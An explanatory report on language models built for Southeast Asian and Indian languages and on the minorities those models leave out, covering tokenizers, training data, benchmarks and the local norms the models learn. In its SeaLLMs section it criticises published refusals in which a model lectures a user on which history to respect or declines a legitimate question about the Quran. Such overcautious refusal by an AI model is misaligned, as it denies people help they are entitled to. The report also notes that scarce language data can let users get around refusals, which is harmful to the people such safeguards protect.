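# National and regional language models in Southeast Asia and India, and the minorities they represent

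## How states rank languages, and how a model learns one

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing. According to figures published in January 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, 95 percent of existing models had been trained mainly on English, or on English mixed with Arabic, Chinese or Japanese. Since 2023, several projects in Southeast Asia and India have tried to serve the peoples neglected by such models. In Southeast Asia, the public research programme AI Singapore builds SEA-LION, and the Chinese company Alibaba builds SeaLLMs. In India, the start-up Sarvam and the publicly funded consortium BharatGen build models for Indian languages. Some of these are sovereign models, which a government backs so that its country controls their data, training and values.

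Builders who call a language model "regional" or "national" imply that it represents the people of that region or nation. Southeast Asia has over 1,200 languages, more than 700 of them in Indonesia. Cambodia, with 17 million inhabitants, has about 27. India's 2011 census recognised 121 languages and grouped many more mother tongues under them. No project covers more than a small part of these languages. Which people a model represents depends partly on how its builders trained it, and partly on how states ranked the languages long before anyone trained a model on them.

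### One national language among many

Indonesia's nationalists chose a form of Malay, for centuries the common language of traders in the archipelago, as the language of their future state. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their reasons were egalitarian. Malay was not tied to a colonial power, it gave no advantage to the largest ethnic groups, and its grammar did not mark social rank as Javanese does. Most Indonesians still do not use Indonesian as their main language of social life. But President Suharto's government promoted it heavily for three decades, and it is now displacing the country's other languages. One assessment classes 440 of them as endangered and twelve as extinct.

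Malay is a state language in Malaysia, meaning one with national or official status. Malaysia made it the medium of instruction in all its schools in the 1970s to give its ethnic groups a common language. Minorities make up about 40 percent of the population, and Malaysians have argued ever since over whether to call the language Bahasa Melayu, which can sound like "the language of the Malays", or Bahasa Malaysia. In southern Thailand, where there has long been conflict over assimilation, the Malay of Pattani is a minority language, meaning the language of a community that is not dominant in its country. The Thai government once viewed teaching it with suspicion. Vietnam recognises minority languages in official policy, but its schools strongly favour Vietnamese. The Carnegie Endowment links that preference to high failure and dropout rates among Hoa, Muong and Tay pupils.

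Such policies matter for AI because they shape what people write. A language used in schools, courts and newspapers builds up a large body of text in a standard spelling. A language that no school teaches often has no agreed spelling and little writing of any kind, even if people speak it every day at home and in the market. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or speech to train on, even if it has many speakers. Minority languages are usually low-resource, but so are some state languages. Indonesian has nearly 200 million speakers and is still short of good data, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

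### India's Eighth Schedule

India ranks its languages by law. The Eighth Schedule of the constitution lists 22 scheduled languages, and the census reports these separately from the rest. Enumerators record whatever name a person gives for their mother tongue, which produced 19,569 different names in 2011 (Office of the Registrar General, India, *Language, India, States and Union Territories*, 2018). Census staff reduced these to 1,369 mother tongues, then grouped those with at least 10,000 speakers into 121 languages, 22 scheduled and 99 non-scheduled. *Different Ways of Counting India's Languages* (Kidwai, 2024) compares the census with the 424 languages in the Ethnologue catalogue and the 780 in the People's Linguistic Survey, and remarks that only the list of 22 really matters for state policy.

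According to official figures, 96.71 percent of Indians have one of the 22 scheduled languages as their mother tongue, so a developer who covers all 22 could say that almost nobody is left out. That percentage depends heavily on which mother tongues the census groups under Hindi. Of the 528 million people the census counts as Hindi speakers, 322 million gave "Hindi" as their mother tongue. The other 206 million, about two in five, gave another name, such as Bhojpuri or Rajasthani. The table compares some of these mother tongues with languages on and off the Schedule, using speaker numbers from the Office of the Registrar General, India.

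| Language or mother tongue | Speakers in 2011 | Official standing |
|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 50.6 million | under Hindi |
| Rajasthani | 25.8 million | under Hindi |
| Maithili | 13.6 million | scheduled since 2004 |
| Magahi | 12.7 million | under Hindi |
| Bhili | 10.4 million | non-scheduled |
| Gondi | 3.0 million | non-scheduled |
| Bodo | 1.5 million | scheduled since 2004 |
| Sanskrit | 24,821 | scheduled since 1950 |

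The Rajya Sabha's *Criteria for inclusion of languages in eighth schedule* (2016) records the government's defence of this grouping. Kiren Rijiju, a home affairs minister, told the upper house of parliament that no linguistic criteria separate a language from a dialect, and that "language" means the variety that has become the standard. On this view, Awadhi and Braj Bhasha are part of what is now Hindi. Linguists would accept much of this. They commonly ask whether speakers understand one another, and *India's Linguistic Diversity* (2022), published by The India Forum, notes that by this test Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi should be a single language, while Rajasthani and Kumauni, another mother tongue grouped under Hindi, should be separate ones. The official grouping follows neither mutual understanding nor number of speakers. The census cannot show whether a Hindi model serves a Bhojpuri speaker,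 so a builder would have to test it.

Languages enter the Schedule through politics. The Schedule listed 14 languages in 1950, and constitutional amendments added Sindhi in 1967, Konkani, Manipuri and Nepali in 1992, and Bodo, Dogri, Maithili and Santali in 2004. Two official committees, in 1996 and 2003, tried and failed to write rules for admission, and the Ministry of Home Affairs still says in *Inclusion of Languages in Eighth Schedule* (2025) that there are "no fixed criteria". Communities campaign for a place because it brings benefits such as the right to sit examinations for the higher civil service in their language. The Ministry's *Inclusion of Languages* (2014) names 38 languages with a claim pending, from Bhojpuri and Gondi to English. Bhili, which has 10.4 million speakers, is not among them, because a claim needs people with the means to press it. Even that may not be enough,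 since Rajasthan's legislature voted unanimously for Rajasthani in 2003 and the claim was still waiting in July 2026, according to ANI's *Rajasthani Diaspora Welcomes Governor's Language Centre Order* (2026).

Indian institutions now also use the Schedule as a list of languages for AI. The upper house of parliament runs AI interpretation in nine languages and plans to extend it to all 22 scheduled languages, according to Prokerala's *Manipuri language to be included in Sansad Bhashini for real-time translation* (2026). The state's translation platform, Bhashini, handles speech in 22 languages and text in 36, including some outside the Schedule. The government has a separate platform for tribal languages, Adi Vaani, whose first release includes Bhili and Gondi, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026). Non-scheduled languages can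 therefore get some AI support, but it tends to come later and on a separate platform.

### Five points at which a language can drop out

Most regional projects start with a base model, a general language model often built by another company. They then continue its pre-training in regional languages, which means training it further on large amounts of text. After that, in post-training, the model learns from examples and from people's preferences how to answer and what to refuse. A language can be left out at five points in this process.

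A state's ranking of languages most plainly affects a model through the list of languages the model supports. Builders collect text and hire speakers for the languages on this list, and the first lists for SEA-LION and SeaLLMs consisted of state languages. Text from the web may still include other languages by accident, but nobody is responsible for how well the model handles them.

A language's place on the list does not indicate how much text is available in it. Earlier research reviewed in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) found that a model's performance in a language rises with that language's share of the training data. Builders can adjust the share with a sampling weight, a number that sets how often one part of the data is drawn relative to the others. If a project has 99 million sentences in one language and 1 million in another, equal weights give the smaller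 language 1 percent of the training data. Giving the smaller language a weight of 10 raises its share to about 9 percent, but the model then trains on the same million sentences ten times and learns less from the repetition than it would from new text.

The tokenizer is easier to overlook. This component cuts text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model reads. It usually builds its vocabulary by starting from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly joining the pair that most often occurs side by side. Common English words end up as single tokens. Words in a script that was rare in the tokenizer's own training text stay in fragments. Fertility measures the outcome:

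fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

In an invented example, the same sentence takes 10 tokens in language A and 50 in language B. A company that charges by the token will bill speakers of B five times as much for it. A model that can hold 100,000 tokens at once has room for 10,000 such sentences in A but only 2,000 in B, so a long document or conversation in B exceeds the limit much sooner. If each language gets a billion tokens of training data, the model trains on 100 million sentences in A and only 20 million in B. A project that reports equal token counts for two languages can therefore have used far more text in one than in the other.

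Real gaps are as large. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) reports that a short Odia sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state" takes 21 tokens with Shravan's own tokenizer and 99 with that of the French company Mistral. Mistral's tokenizer has no tokens for Odia letters and breaks each one into three bytes, even though Odia is a scheduled language with 37.5 million speakers and a state of its own. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, uses the same tokenizer. Users can't fix the problem, as Somide (2026) points out in *The African Language Tax*, a study of the same effect in 20 African languages, because the extra tokens are determined when the tokenizer is built and added to every later request.

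A shortage of text is the usual explanation, but Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, found another cause in a rule that dates from OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. Many tokenizers split text into words before they join any pieces, and the rule defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. In Thai, Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Hindi, most vowels are signs attached to a consonant, which the Unicode standard classes as marks, not letters. The rule cuts the word at each of these signs, and the tokenizer cannot join pieces across a cut. It produces about nine times as many pieces as a corrected rule in Thai, five times as many in Khmer and three times as many in Hindi, but makes no difference in the Latin alphabet. When they raised the share of Nepali in their tokenizer's training text from 5 to 95 percent, fertility changed by 1.7 percent under the old rule and 33.9 percent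 under the corrected one.

These scripts need the corrected rule, but the correction alone is not enough. OpenAI's newer tokenizer has it, yet *DeepSEA* (2026), a test of models in 12 Southeast Asian languages, puts the fertility of Lao at nearly 7 with GPT-5 and at 2.3 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Lao has no spaces between words, so the exact values depend on how one divides the text, but the gap between the two tokenizers is real, and Google's covers Lao better.

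*The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models across 16 African languages and found lower accuracy where fertility was higher, though the link was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. Languages with high fertility also tend to have little training text, so it is hard to tell whether the tokenizer causes the lower accuracy. Regmi and colleagues isolated the tokenizer's effect by training small models that differed only in the tokenizer. With the same amount of computing, the model with the corrected rule was 4.43 percent better at predicting unseen Nepali text. They trained each model only once and did not test practical tasks, but their experiment is clearer evidence that the tokenizer itself harms learning. The harm looks moderate compared with the effect on price.

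The tokenizer's penalty does not follow how states rank languages. The vowel rule penalizes Thai and Khmer, which are state languages, but not Sundanese, a regional language of Indonesia that people now mostly write in Latin letters. A project that adopts a base model normally adopts its tokenizer too, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) acknowledges that more text cannot fully make up for this handicap.

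Post-training is the next stage at which a language can be left out. People write example answers and judge which of two replies is better, and projects do much of this work in English or a few large languages. A model may therefore understand a question in a small language but answer it clumsily. The Carnegie Endowment reports researchers' warnings that scarce data in a language can also lead to unsafe or invented answers and make it easier for users to get around a model's refusals.

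Testing comes last, and a model's failures in an untested language can go unnoticed. *DeepSEA* found a marked drop in performance on low-resource languages, but it covers only 12 languages. *SEA-BED* (2025), which tests the models that search engines use to compare texts, included Tetum, an official language of Timor-Leste. It found no Tetum tokens in any of 13 models, and their scores on Tetum were the worst of any Southeast Asian language. Vocabulary doesn't fully explain the scores, since Filipino had the most tokens but still scored below Indonesian.

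### Speaking a language and reflecting its norms

All five points concern whether a model can use a language. Whether its answers fit the beliefs and values of the language's speakers is a separate matter. Builders address this mostly in post-training, through alignment, which means making a model's answers follow chosen values and norms.

A model's fluency in a community's language is separate from how well it represents that community. A model could write fluent Pattani Malay but, when asked about schooling in the Thai south, give the view of the ministry in Bangkok rather than the community's. Another might know only Thai and English but reflect the community's norms fairly well, because its builders worked with people from Pattani on how it should discuss religion, family and the conflict. A grandmother who speaks only Malay still couldn't use it.

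A model that learns a language's vocabulary and grammar from text also picks up the outlook of the people who wrote or translated it. The Carnegie Endowment warns that a collection of text in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, may lean against the establishment, because Singlish appears mostly on social media and seldom in newspapers or official speech. Text in many minority languages could well lean the other way, if the little that exists consists of government notices, schoolbooks and translations of scripture.

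## SEA-LION: Singapore's public model for Southeast Asia

SEA-LION is short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. AI Singapore, a national programme at the National University of Singapore, released the first version in 2023. Singapore's National Research Foundation pays for the work, although the model is for a region of nearly 700 million people, almost all of them citizens of other countries.

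*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the team's paper on version 3, presents the model as a remedy for a "representation gap" between English and the region's languages. The team also promises to represent cultures. In GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, a team member describes working with "culture owners", linguists and native speakers who supply data and check whether the model's answers fit their language and culture.

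### Whose model is underneath

AI Singapore trained version 1 from scratch on 980 billion tokens, with its own tokenizer. According to the model's documentation, AI Singapore's *sea-lion-7b*, English made up 63.5 percent of the training text, computer code 14 percent and Chinese 9 percent. Nine other languages of the region shared the remaining 13 percent, half of which was Vietnamese. AI Singapore had only 0.72 billion tokens of Malay and 0.27 billion of Lao, so the two languages came to 0.3 and 0.1 percent of the total even though their text was used four times over. For post-training, AI Singapore used thousands of English and Indonesian examples and a smaller pool in other languages, according to its *SEA-LION-v1-7B-IT*.

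The later versions adapt base models from other organisations, which chose the initial training data, so AI Singapore decides only what text to add. Version 2 used Llama 3 from the American company Meta, and version 3 used both Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. Version 4 started from Gemma 3, and in November 2025 AI Singapore added a model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which eCommerceNews Asia described as light enough for consumer hardware. AI Singapore's download page, *SEA-LION v4*, also offers a model built on Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model. Version 4.8, from September 2026, uses Nemotron 3 from the American chipmaker NVIDIA.

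For some languages, the choice of base model matters more than the adaptation. When Ng and colleagues tested understanding, writing and reasoning in Tamil, the unadapted Gemma 2 scored 52.3 and the unadapted Llama 3.1 scored 15.4. Their training raised Llama's score to 43.6, which was still below that of the unadapted Gemma.

### Eleven languages, then seven

Version 3 supports English, Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Malay, Thai, Burmese, Lao, Filipino, Tamil and Khmer. Each is a state language somewhere in Southeast Asia, and Ng and colleagues count all eleven as Southeast Asian languages. They report that 55 percent of the continued pre-training used Southeast Asian languages, with English counted separately, so the figure includes Chinese.

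According to a footnote in the paper, Tamil is included because it is an official language of Singapore and is also spoken elsewhere in the region, for instance in Malaysia. Tamil speakers are a small minority in both countries. A list of state languages can therefore include a minority's language if a state has made it official.

The builders also use the list to choose which text to keep. For version 3, they used a program to identify the language of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept only those in languages on the list. They discarded any page the program identified as Javanese.

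Some later models cover fewer languages. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a competing model for the region, the Gemma-based model in version 4 had continued pre-training on about 500 billion tokens in all eleven languages, while the Qwen-based model had about 100 billion in seven: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese. Leaving out English and Chinese does little harm, since Qwen already handles both well, but the omission of Khmer and Lao is harder to defend because Ng and colleagues had named them among the languages that existing models neglect. AI Singapore's May 2026 version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, covers the same seven languages.

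Being on the longer list does not guarantee a language much training text either. In AI Singapore's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B*, Filipino, Tamil, Malay, Khmer, Lao and Burmese together make up 15.5 percent of the training tokens. Khmer text was so scarce that the developers added machine-generated text.

### Javanese in version 4.8

By common estimates, around 70 million people speak Javanese as their first language, about twice as many as speak Burmese. Burmese is the state language of Myanmar, and Malay is a state language in Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei. Javanese has no such status in Indonesia, although the Javanese are the country's largest ethnic group and most of its presidents have been Javanese. A regional model that neglects Javanese is unlikely to serve smaller languages better.

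Version 1's training data contained no Javanese text. AI Singapore listed Javanese and Sundanese as languages that version 3.5 supports, but did not list either as a language used in its instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example questions and answers.

Version 4.8 does include some Javanese. AI Singapore assembled a corpus of 150 billion tokens for its continued pre-training and gave each part a sampling weight:

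- Questions and answers in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese have a weight of 10 for each language.
- Code, mathematics and reasoning have a weight of 2.5 for each dataset.
- Parallel text, which pairs sentences in a regional language with their English translations, has a weight of 2 or less for each language.

Malay and Burmese are in both the first and third groups, while Javanese and Sundanese are only in the third. The weights show where the builders put the emphasis, but not how many tokens each language received. The type of text also matters, because parallel text teaches a model to translate, which is different from answering a question well. An English sentence also gives few clues about the social rank that Javanese has to mark.

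Post-training widens the difference because AI Singapore used equal proportions of examples in English and the seven languages of the Qwen-based model, and none in Javanese.

By contrast, Filipino, the national language of the Philippines, was included in post-training, but the corpus for continued pre-training contained no dedicated Filipino text, a gap the developers acknowledge. State languages can therefore be disadvantaged too. The tokenizer is another example, because AI Singapore kept NVIDIA's, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. Javanese and Sundanese probably avoid most of this increase because they are now usually written in Latin script.

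### Learning to answer from a larger model

In post-training, version 4.8 mostly learned to imitate Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger NVIDIA model. The smaller model, called the student, writes an answer. At each position in that answer, the larger model, called the teacher, supplies the probabilities it would have given to the likeliest next tokens. Training then shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The quantity to reduce is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

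divergence = sum over possible tokens of p(student) × log [p(student) ÷ p(teacher)]

If the student gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that word adds 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15, to the sum (using natural logarithms). If the teacher had also given it 0.5, it would add nothing. The student therefore learns above all to avoid words to which the teacher gives a low probability.

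This is an efficient way to pass on skill, but the student model also picks up the teacher's weaknesses. If Nemotron is bad at politely turning down an invitation in Malay, the student will tend to be bad at it too. Earlier versions also depended on other models. In the second stage of version 3's post-training, Ng and colleagues used about 7.3 million question-and-answer pairs. Models from Google and Alibaba had generated 5 million of them in Southeast Asian languages, and most of the rest were in English. The team also collected examples written by native speakers, but these can only have made up a small part of the data.

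AI Singapore leaves some of the norms entirely to developers and users. The documentation for version 4.5 warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells them to do that work themselves. A company that adapts SEA-LION for its customers therefore has to decide what the model should refuse.

### SEA-HELM and who gains

AI Singapore measures its models with its own benchmark, SEA-HELM. Its designers, Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025), object to tests machine-translated from English because these contain translation errors and often miss local meanings. They prefer material originally written in the language being tested, and otherwise mostly rely on human translation. Native speakers took part at each stage of planning and building the datasets. The team removed tasks about capital letters from the instruction-following test, for example, since Burmese, Tamil and Thai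 do not have them. A model that follows an instruction but answers in the wrong language loses credit.

In the original conversation test, OpenAI's GPT-4, rather than a person, compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Susanto and colleagues offer the annotators' demographics only on request, to protect their anonymity, so readers cannot tell from the paper which regions, religions or classes the native speakers came from.

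SEA-HELM began with Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and AI Singapore has since added Malay and Burmese. The table compares the overall scores of the larger version 4.8 model, which has 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with those of the Nemotron model it started from.

| Language | Nemotron 3 | SEA-LION 4.8 | Gain | Questions and answers at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
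| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 | 34.52 | yes |
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 | 26.37 | yes |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 | 15.05 | yes |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 | 12.05 | no |
| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 | 4.59 | yes |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 | 4.09 | no |
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 | 2.32 | yes |

Among these seven languages, those that Nemotron handled worst gained the most from adaptation. It cut the gap between Indonesian and Burmese from 66 points to 42, but Burmese still scores less than half as much as Indonesian. The smaller version 4.8 model, with 30 billion parameters, scores only 10.61 in Burmese, which matters to users who cannot afford to run the larger one.

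All seven are state languages. SEA-HELM has no scores for Khmer or Lao, which have the tokenizer problem, or for Javanese. Ng and colleagues had earlier tested version 3 in only four of its eleven languages because they found no proper benchmarks for languages such as Lao and Khmer.

SEA-HELM now includes SEA-SafeguardBench, which tests whether a model recognises requests and answers that are inappropriate in a local culture. The larger model's overall safety score rose from 0 to 65.55 in Tamil and from 21.35 to 34.73 in Malay. It fell from 55.19 to 49.32 in Indonesian and from 45.18 to 41.89 in Filipino, so a model with better command of a language is evidently not always better at recognising what its speakers find unacceptable.

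### KALAHI and the norms of Filipinos

Researchers often test a model's cultural fit by comparing its answers with national opinion surveys. Susanto and colleagues call this approach "top-down", because outsiders often choose the questions and the results describe whole populations. They wanted to test how people act in everyday situations, so AI Singapore worked with native Filipino speakers from the Philippines to write KALAHI, a set of 150 prompts about situations a Filipino might encounter in daily life. In the original form, a model has to pick the culturally appropriate response. For version 4.8, AI Singapore added a harder form in which the model writes its own response and another model grades it against criteria for that prompt.

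This is a better source of norms than a survey designed abroad, and version 4.8 seems to have benefited from it. The larger model's score in the cultural category, which for Filipino includes KALAHI, rose from 53.07 to 71.72.

It is less clear which Filipinos the test represents. Filipino is a standard language based largely on Tagalog, the language of the Manila region. The country has more than a hundred other languages, and millions of people grow up speaking Cebuano or Ilocano. Many also speak Filipino, so the participants may have included some of them. But recruiting by language does not ensure that the participants include Cebuano farmers or Muslims from Mindanao. Scoring also requires some agreement about which response is appropriate. KALAHI can therefore capture norms that most Filipino speakers share, but it is poorly suited to norms on which Filipinos disagree, and minorities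 often differ from the majority on those.

### The builders' replies

SEA-LION's builders could answer the complaint that they favour state languages by pointing to a lack of data in the others, but scarcity alone cannot explain why the first version included Malay and Lao and left out Javanese. Susanto and colleagues blame slow progress on a lack of training and test material online, and they are surely right about most of the region's 1,200 languages. However, AI Singapore found a substantial amount of Javanese when it worked on a family of models called Sahabat-AI with GoTo, the Indonesian company that runs the ride-hailing and delivery app Gojek. To train GoTo's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1*, the partners found 0.92 billion tokens of Javanese and 0.39 billion of Sundanese, before any repetition. The Javanese total is larger than the Malay total in SEA-LION's first version, and the Sundanese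 total is larger than the Lao, though the comparison is rough because the two projects used different tokenizers.

A second reply is that training on one language improves a model's performance in related languages. The developers of version 4.8 use parallel text partly for this purpose, and they attribute the improvement in Filipino to transfer from other languages and to the model's broader multilingual gains. But post-training included Filipino, so the four-point rise is weak evidence for transfer. Sahabat-AI allows a better test because its builders started from SEA-LION version 3, which was based on Gemma 2, and GoTo published scores for all three models.

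| Model | Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 58.57 | 63.76 | 54.58 |
| SEA-LION version 3 | 62.44 | 63.36 | 56.94 |
| Sahabat-AI version 1 | 60.04 | 69.88 | 62.45 |

SEA-LION's training raised the Indonesian score by almost four points and the Sundanese score by more than two, but barely changed the Javanese score. The partners then trained the model directly on Javanese and Sundanese, and those scores rose by 6.5 and 5.5 points, although each language made up only 3 percent of the data. The Indonesian score fell by 2.4 points, even though Indonesian made up more than half of the data. The tests used samples of 100 to 1,000 items per dataset, so differences of a point or less mean little. The larger differences suggest that transfer from other languages cannot replace training on text in the language itself, and that a modest amount of such text can raise scores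 considerably.

Sahabat-AI is also the best evidence for the builders' third reply, that communities can adapt the model themselves. AI Singapore publishes SEA-LION's weights, the model's trained parameters, for anyone to download and train further. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* cites Sahabat-AI as an example of what others have built on SEA-LION. But it was a large technology company that adapted the model, with AI Singapore's staff as co-developers and 32 high-end chips running for a week.

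Not all later adaptations were built on SEA-LION. An updated Sahabat-AI added Balinese and Batak, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*. In October 2026 GoTo released a model, built directly on Google's Gemma 3, for Indonesian and the same four regional languages. Yeo (2026) reports in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public* that GoTo used about 10 billion tokens in those regional languages and worked with Universitas Sumatra Utara to collect contemporary Batak text. GoTo says the model beat open models of similar size in all four regional languages.

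Individuals can also adapt open models, on a much smaller scale. A developer using the name timothydillan trained Google's Gemma 4 on about 25 million tokens of Balinese and published the result as *gemma4-e2b-balinese-cpt*. Open weights let others fill gaps that AI Singapore leaves, but these adaptations could start from Google's models just as well. They also serve languages with millions of speakers, while a community of a few thousand would first have to produce the training text.

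## SeaLLMs: Alibaba's models and the promise to follow local norms

Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, released the first SeaLLMs in December 2023, within days of SEA-LION's debut. They covered English, Chinese and eight Southeast Asian languages: Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Malay, Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Tagalog. Like AI Singapore, DAMO discarded text in any other language.

AI Singapore had spoken of representing cultures with SEA-LION, but Alibaba also promised that its models would follow local law. *SeaLLMs* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states that the models "respect and reflect local cultural norms, customs, stylistic preferences, and legal considerations".

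### Adapting Llama 2

The base model was Meta's Llama 2, whose tokenizer had 32,000 tokens and broke most Asian scripts into bytes. The builders split sample texts with this tokenizer, then joined neighbouring pieces wherever the result was also a token in NLLB, a translation system for about 200 languages. After removing rare pieces, they had 16,512 new tokens. The number of tokens needed for a Burmese sentence fell from 9.9 to 1.9 times what its English equivalent takes with ChatGPT's tokenizer. For Lao, the ratio fell from 13.5 to 2.1. A project that adopts a base model can therefore improve that model's tokenizer, although AI Singapore chose not to in SEA-LION 4.8.

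Continued pre-training began with Vietnamese, Indonesian and Thai, alongside English and Chinese. The builders added the other five languages later, with roughly a tenth as much text or less. This slightly weakened performance in the earlier languages. On questions from real school exams, the Vietnamese score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 percent and the Thai score from 36.9 to 36.4. A builder who supports fewer languages can therefore cite a real but modest trade-off.

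### How the models learned norms

English made up 96.7 percent of the example questions and answers that Nguyen and colleagues collected for post-training. To keep English from dominating, they used most of the English examples in an intermediate stage and a smaller, balanced set afterwards. Much of the Southeast Asian material was translated or machine-generated, then checked, filtered and edited by native speakers. The builders found this more efficient than having people write answers from scratch, but it also means that native speakers often corrected a model's answer instead of supplying their own idea of a good one.

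Next came preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Builders usually pay people to rank the answers, or have a stronger model do it. Nguyen and colleagues had their own model produce the pairs, partly because ChatGPT's tokenizer would have made the work up to 17 times as expensive in some languages. They then used a method called direct preference optimization, which reduces this quantity for each pair:

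loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, and p₀ is the probability before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With β set to 1, the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket equals log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

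The formula doesn't check whether the "better" answer really is better. When the model ranks the answers itself, this stage can strengthen norms it has already learned, but it adds no new judgement from the people concerned. Outsiders also can't tell what the model was prompted to prefer, because the prompting method is proprietary.

Most of the local norms must therefore have come from the safety data. Besides general rules, the builders collected material by hand on culturally and legally sensitive topics in each country. Linguists wrote local safety questions for the test set, but only in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Thai. GPT-4 graded the answers. The paper ends by claiming that human evaluations confirmed that the models fit local norms and law, but it reports no results from such an evaluation.

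Neither this paper nor the later one on SeaLLMs 3 explains who decided what counts as a local norm, who chose the sensitive topics, which communities the native speakers came from, or what happened when they disagreed.

### What following local law can mean

Alibaba's documentation for the first release, SeaLLMs, contains three examples in which ChatGPT answers and SeaLLM refuses. In one, a user asks in Vietnamese how to win people over to the Republic of Vietnam, the anti-communist state in the south that fell in 1975. ChatGPT suggests building networks and alliances for a new regime. SeaLLM declines and advises the user to learn and respect the history of modern Vietnam. The developers comment that ChatGPT was explaining how to plot a coup, which is a serious crime.

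In the Thai example, a user asks how to prevent the king from ascending the throne. SeaLLM replies that it cannot comment, and the builders note that the law punishes such an act. In the Indonesian example, a user asks whether the Quran contains scientific errors, as some people claim, and SeaLLM replies that it cannot help. The builders object that ChatGPT lists views that are "highly controversial" and might cause unrest, but they cite no law in this case.

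The Vietnamese and Thai refusals protect the political order, and the Indonesian one protects the majority's religion. None protects a minority, although three hand-picked examples cannot show what the rest of the safety data contains. A company that wants people in Vietnam or Thailand to use its model has good reason to obey the law there, and so do its users. But the Vietnamese answer goes beyond obeying the law by telling the user which history to respect, which a model can avoid doing while still declining to help with a coup. The Indonesian refusal doesn't even serve believers well, since it doesn't help a Muslim student looking for scholars' replies to the claim.

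Another problem is that laws apply by country, but a chatbot can often identify only the language of the question. A Vietnamese speaker in California, where supporting the old republic is legal, would get the answer meant for Vietnam. Malay speakers in Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei live under different laws on religion and speech. SeaLLM's published refusals in Thai and Indonesian give no reason. A model that must refuse could at least name the country and the law concerned, so that the user knows a restriction applies.

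### SeaLLMs 3 and its safety tests

The series moved quickly from one base model to another. Elina Noor and Binya Kanitroj, in their Carnegie Endowment paper on the region's models, list Llama 2 in December 2023, Mistral in February 2024, Google's Gemma in April and Alibaba's own Qwen2 in July. The Qwen2 version, SeaLLMs 3, added Tamil and Javanese, bringing the total to twelve languages, though Javanese is not a state language.

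*SeaLLMs 3* (Zhang, Chan et al., 2025) describes a cheaper alternative to ordinary continued pre-training. Earlier research had found that about 0.1 percent of a model's parameters handle a particular language. The builders located these parameters for each Southeast Asian language, trained them separately and merged the results, without changing the parameters for English and Chinese. The method was meant to improve the Southeast Asian languages without weakening English and Chinese, and exam scores in those two languages stayed almost the same as Qwen2's.

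The gains were uneven. In translation into Lao, the score rose from 11.1 with Qwen2 to 26.3, and in Khmer from 19.3 to 27.3. Adding Javanese to the list did little for translation into that language, where the score rose only from 29.4 to 29.9.

Safety in Javanese improved more. Zhang and colleagues asked the models malicious questions, translated the replies into English and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether they were harmful. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

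| Language | Qwen2 | SeaLLMs 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| Chinese | 87.3 | 92.7 | 5.4 |
| Vietnamese | 73.0 | 83.8 | 10.8 |
| Thai | 63.8 | 73.3 | 9.5 |
| Javanese | 43.8 | 60.0 | 16.2 |

Safety improved most in Javanese, but two in five replies were still unsafe, compared with about one in fourteen in Chinese. These figures cover malicious requests in general, so they are weak evidence of how well the model follows a country's norms. The replies were also judged in English translation, which hides details such as whether a Javanese reply used the right level of respect.

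Another test measured whether a model declines to answer questions about people or things that do not exist. Its F1 score is high only if the model declines most of these questions and few of the answerable ones. SeaLLMs 3 averaged 81.7 across English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai and Indonesian, compared with 57.6 for Qwen2. But neither test covered Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Malay, Tagalog or Tamil, which make up half the model's languages.

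### Babel and the choice by number of speakers

In 2025 the team began choosing languages by number of speakers. Its new model, Babel, covers the 25 most spoken languages and, according to the SeaLLMs project page, supports over 90 percent of the world's population. The figure can only be that high if it includes people who speak one of the 25 as a second language, such as Balinese speakers who learned Indonesian at school.

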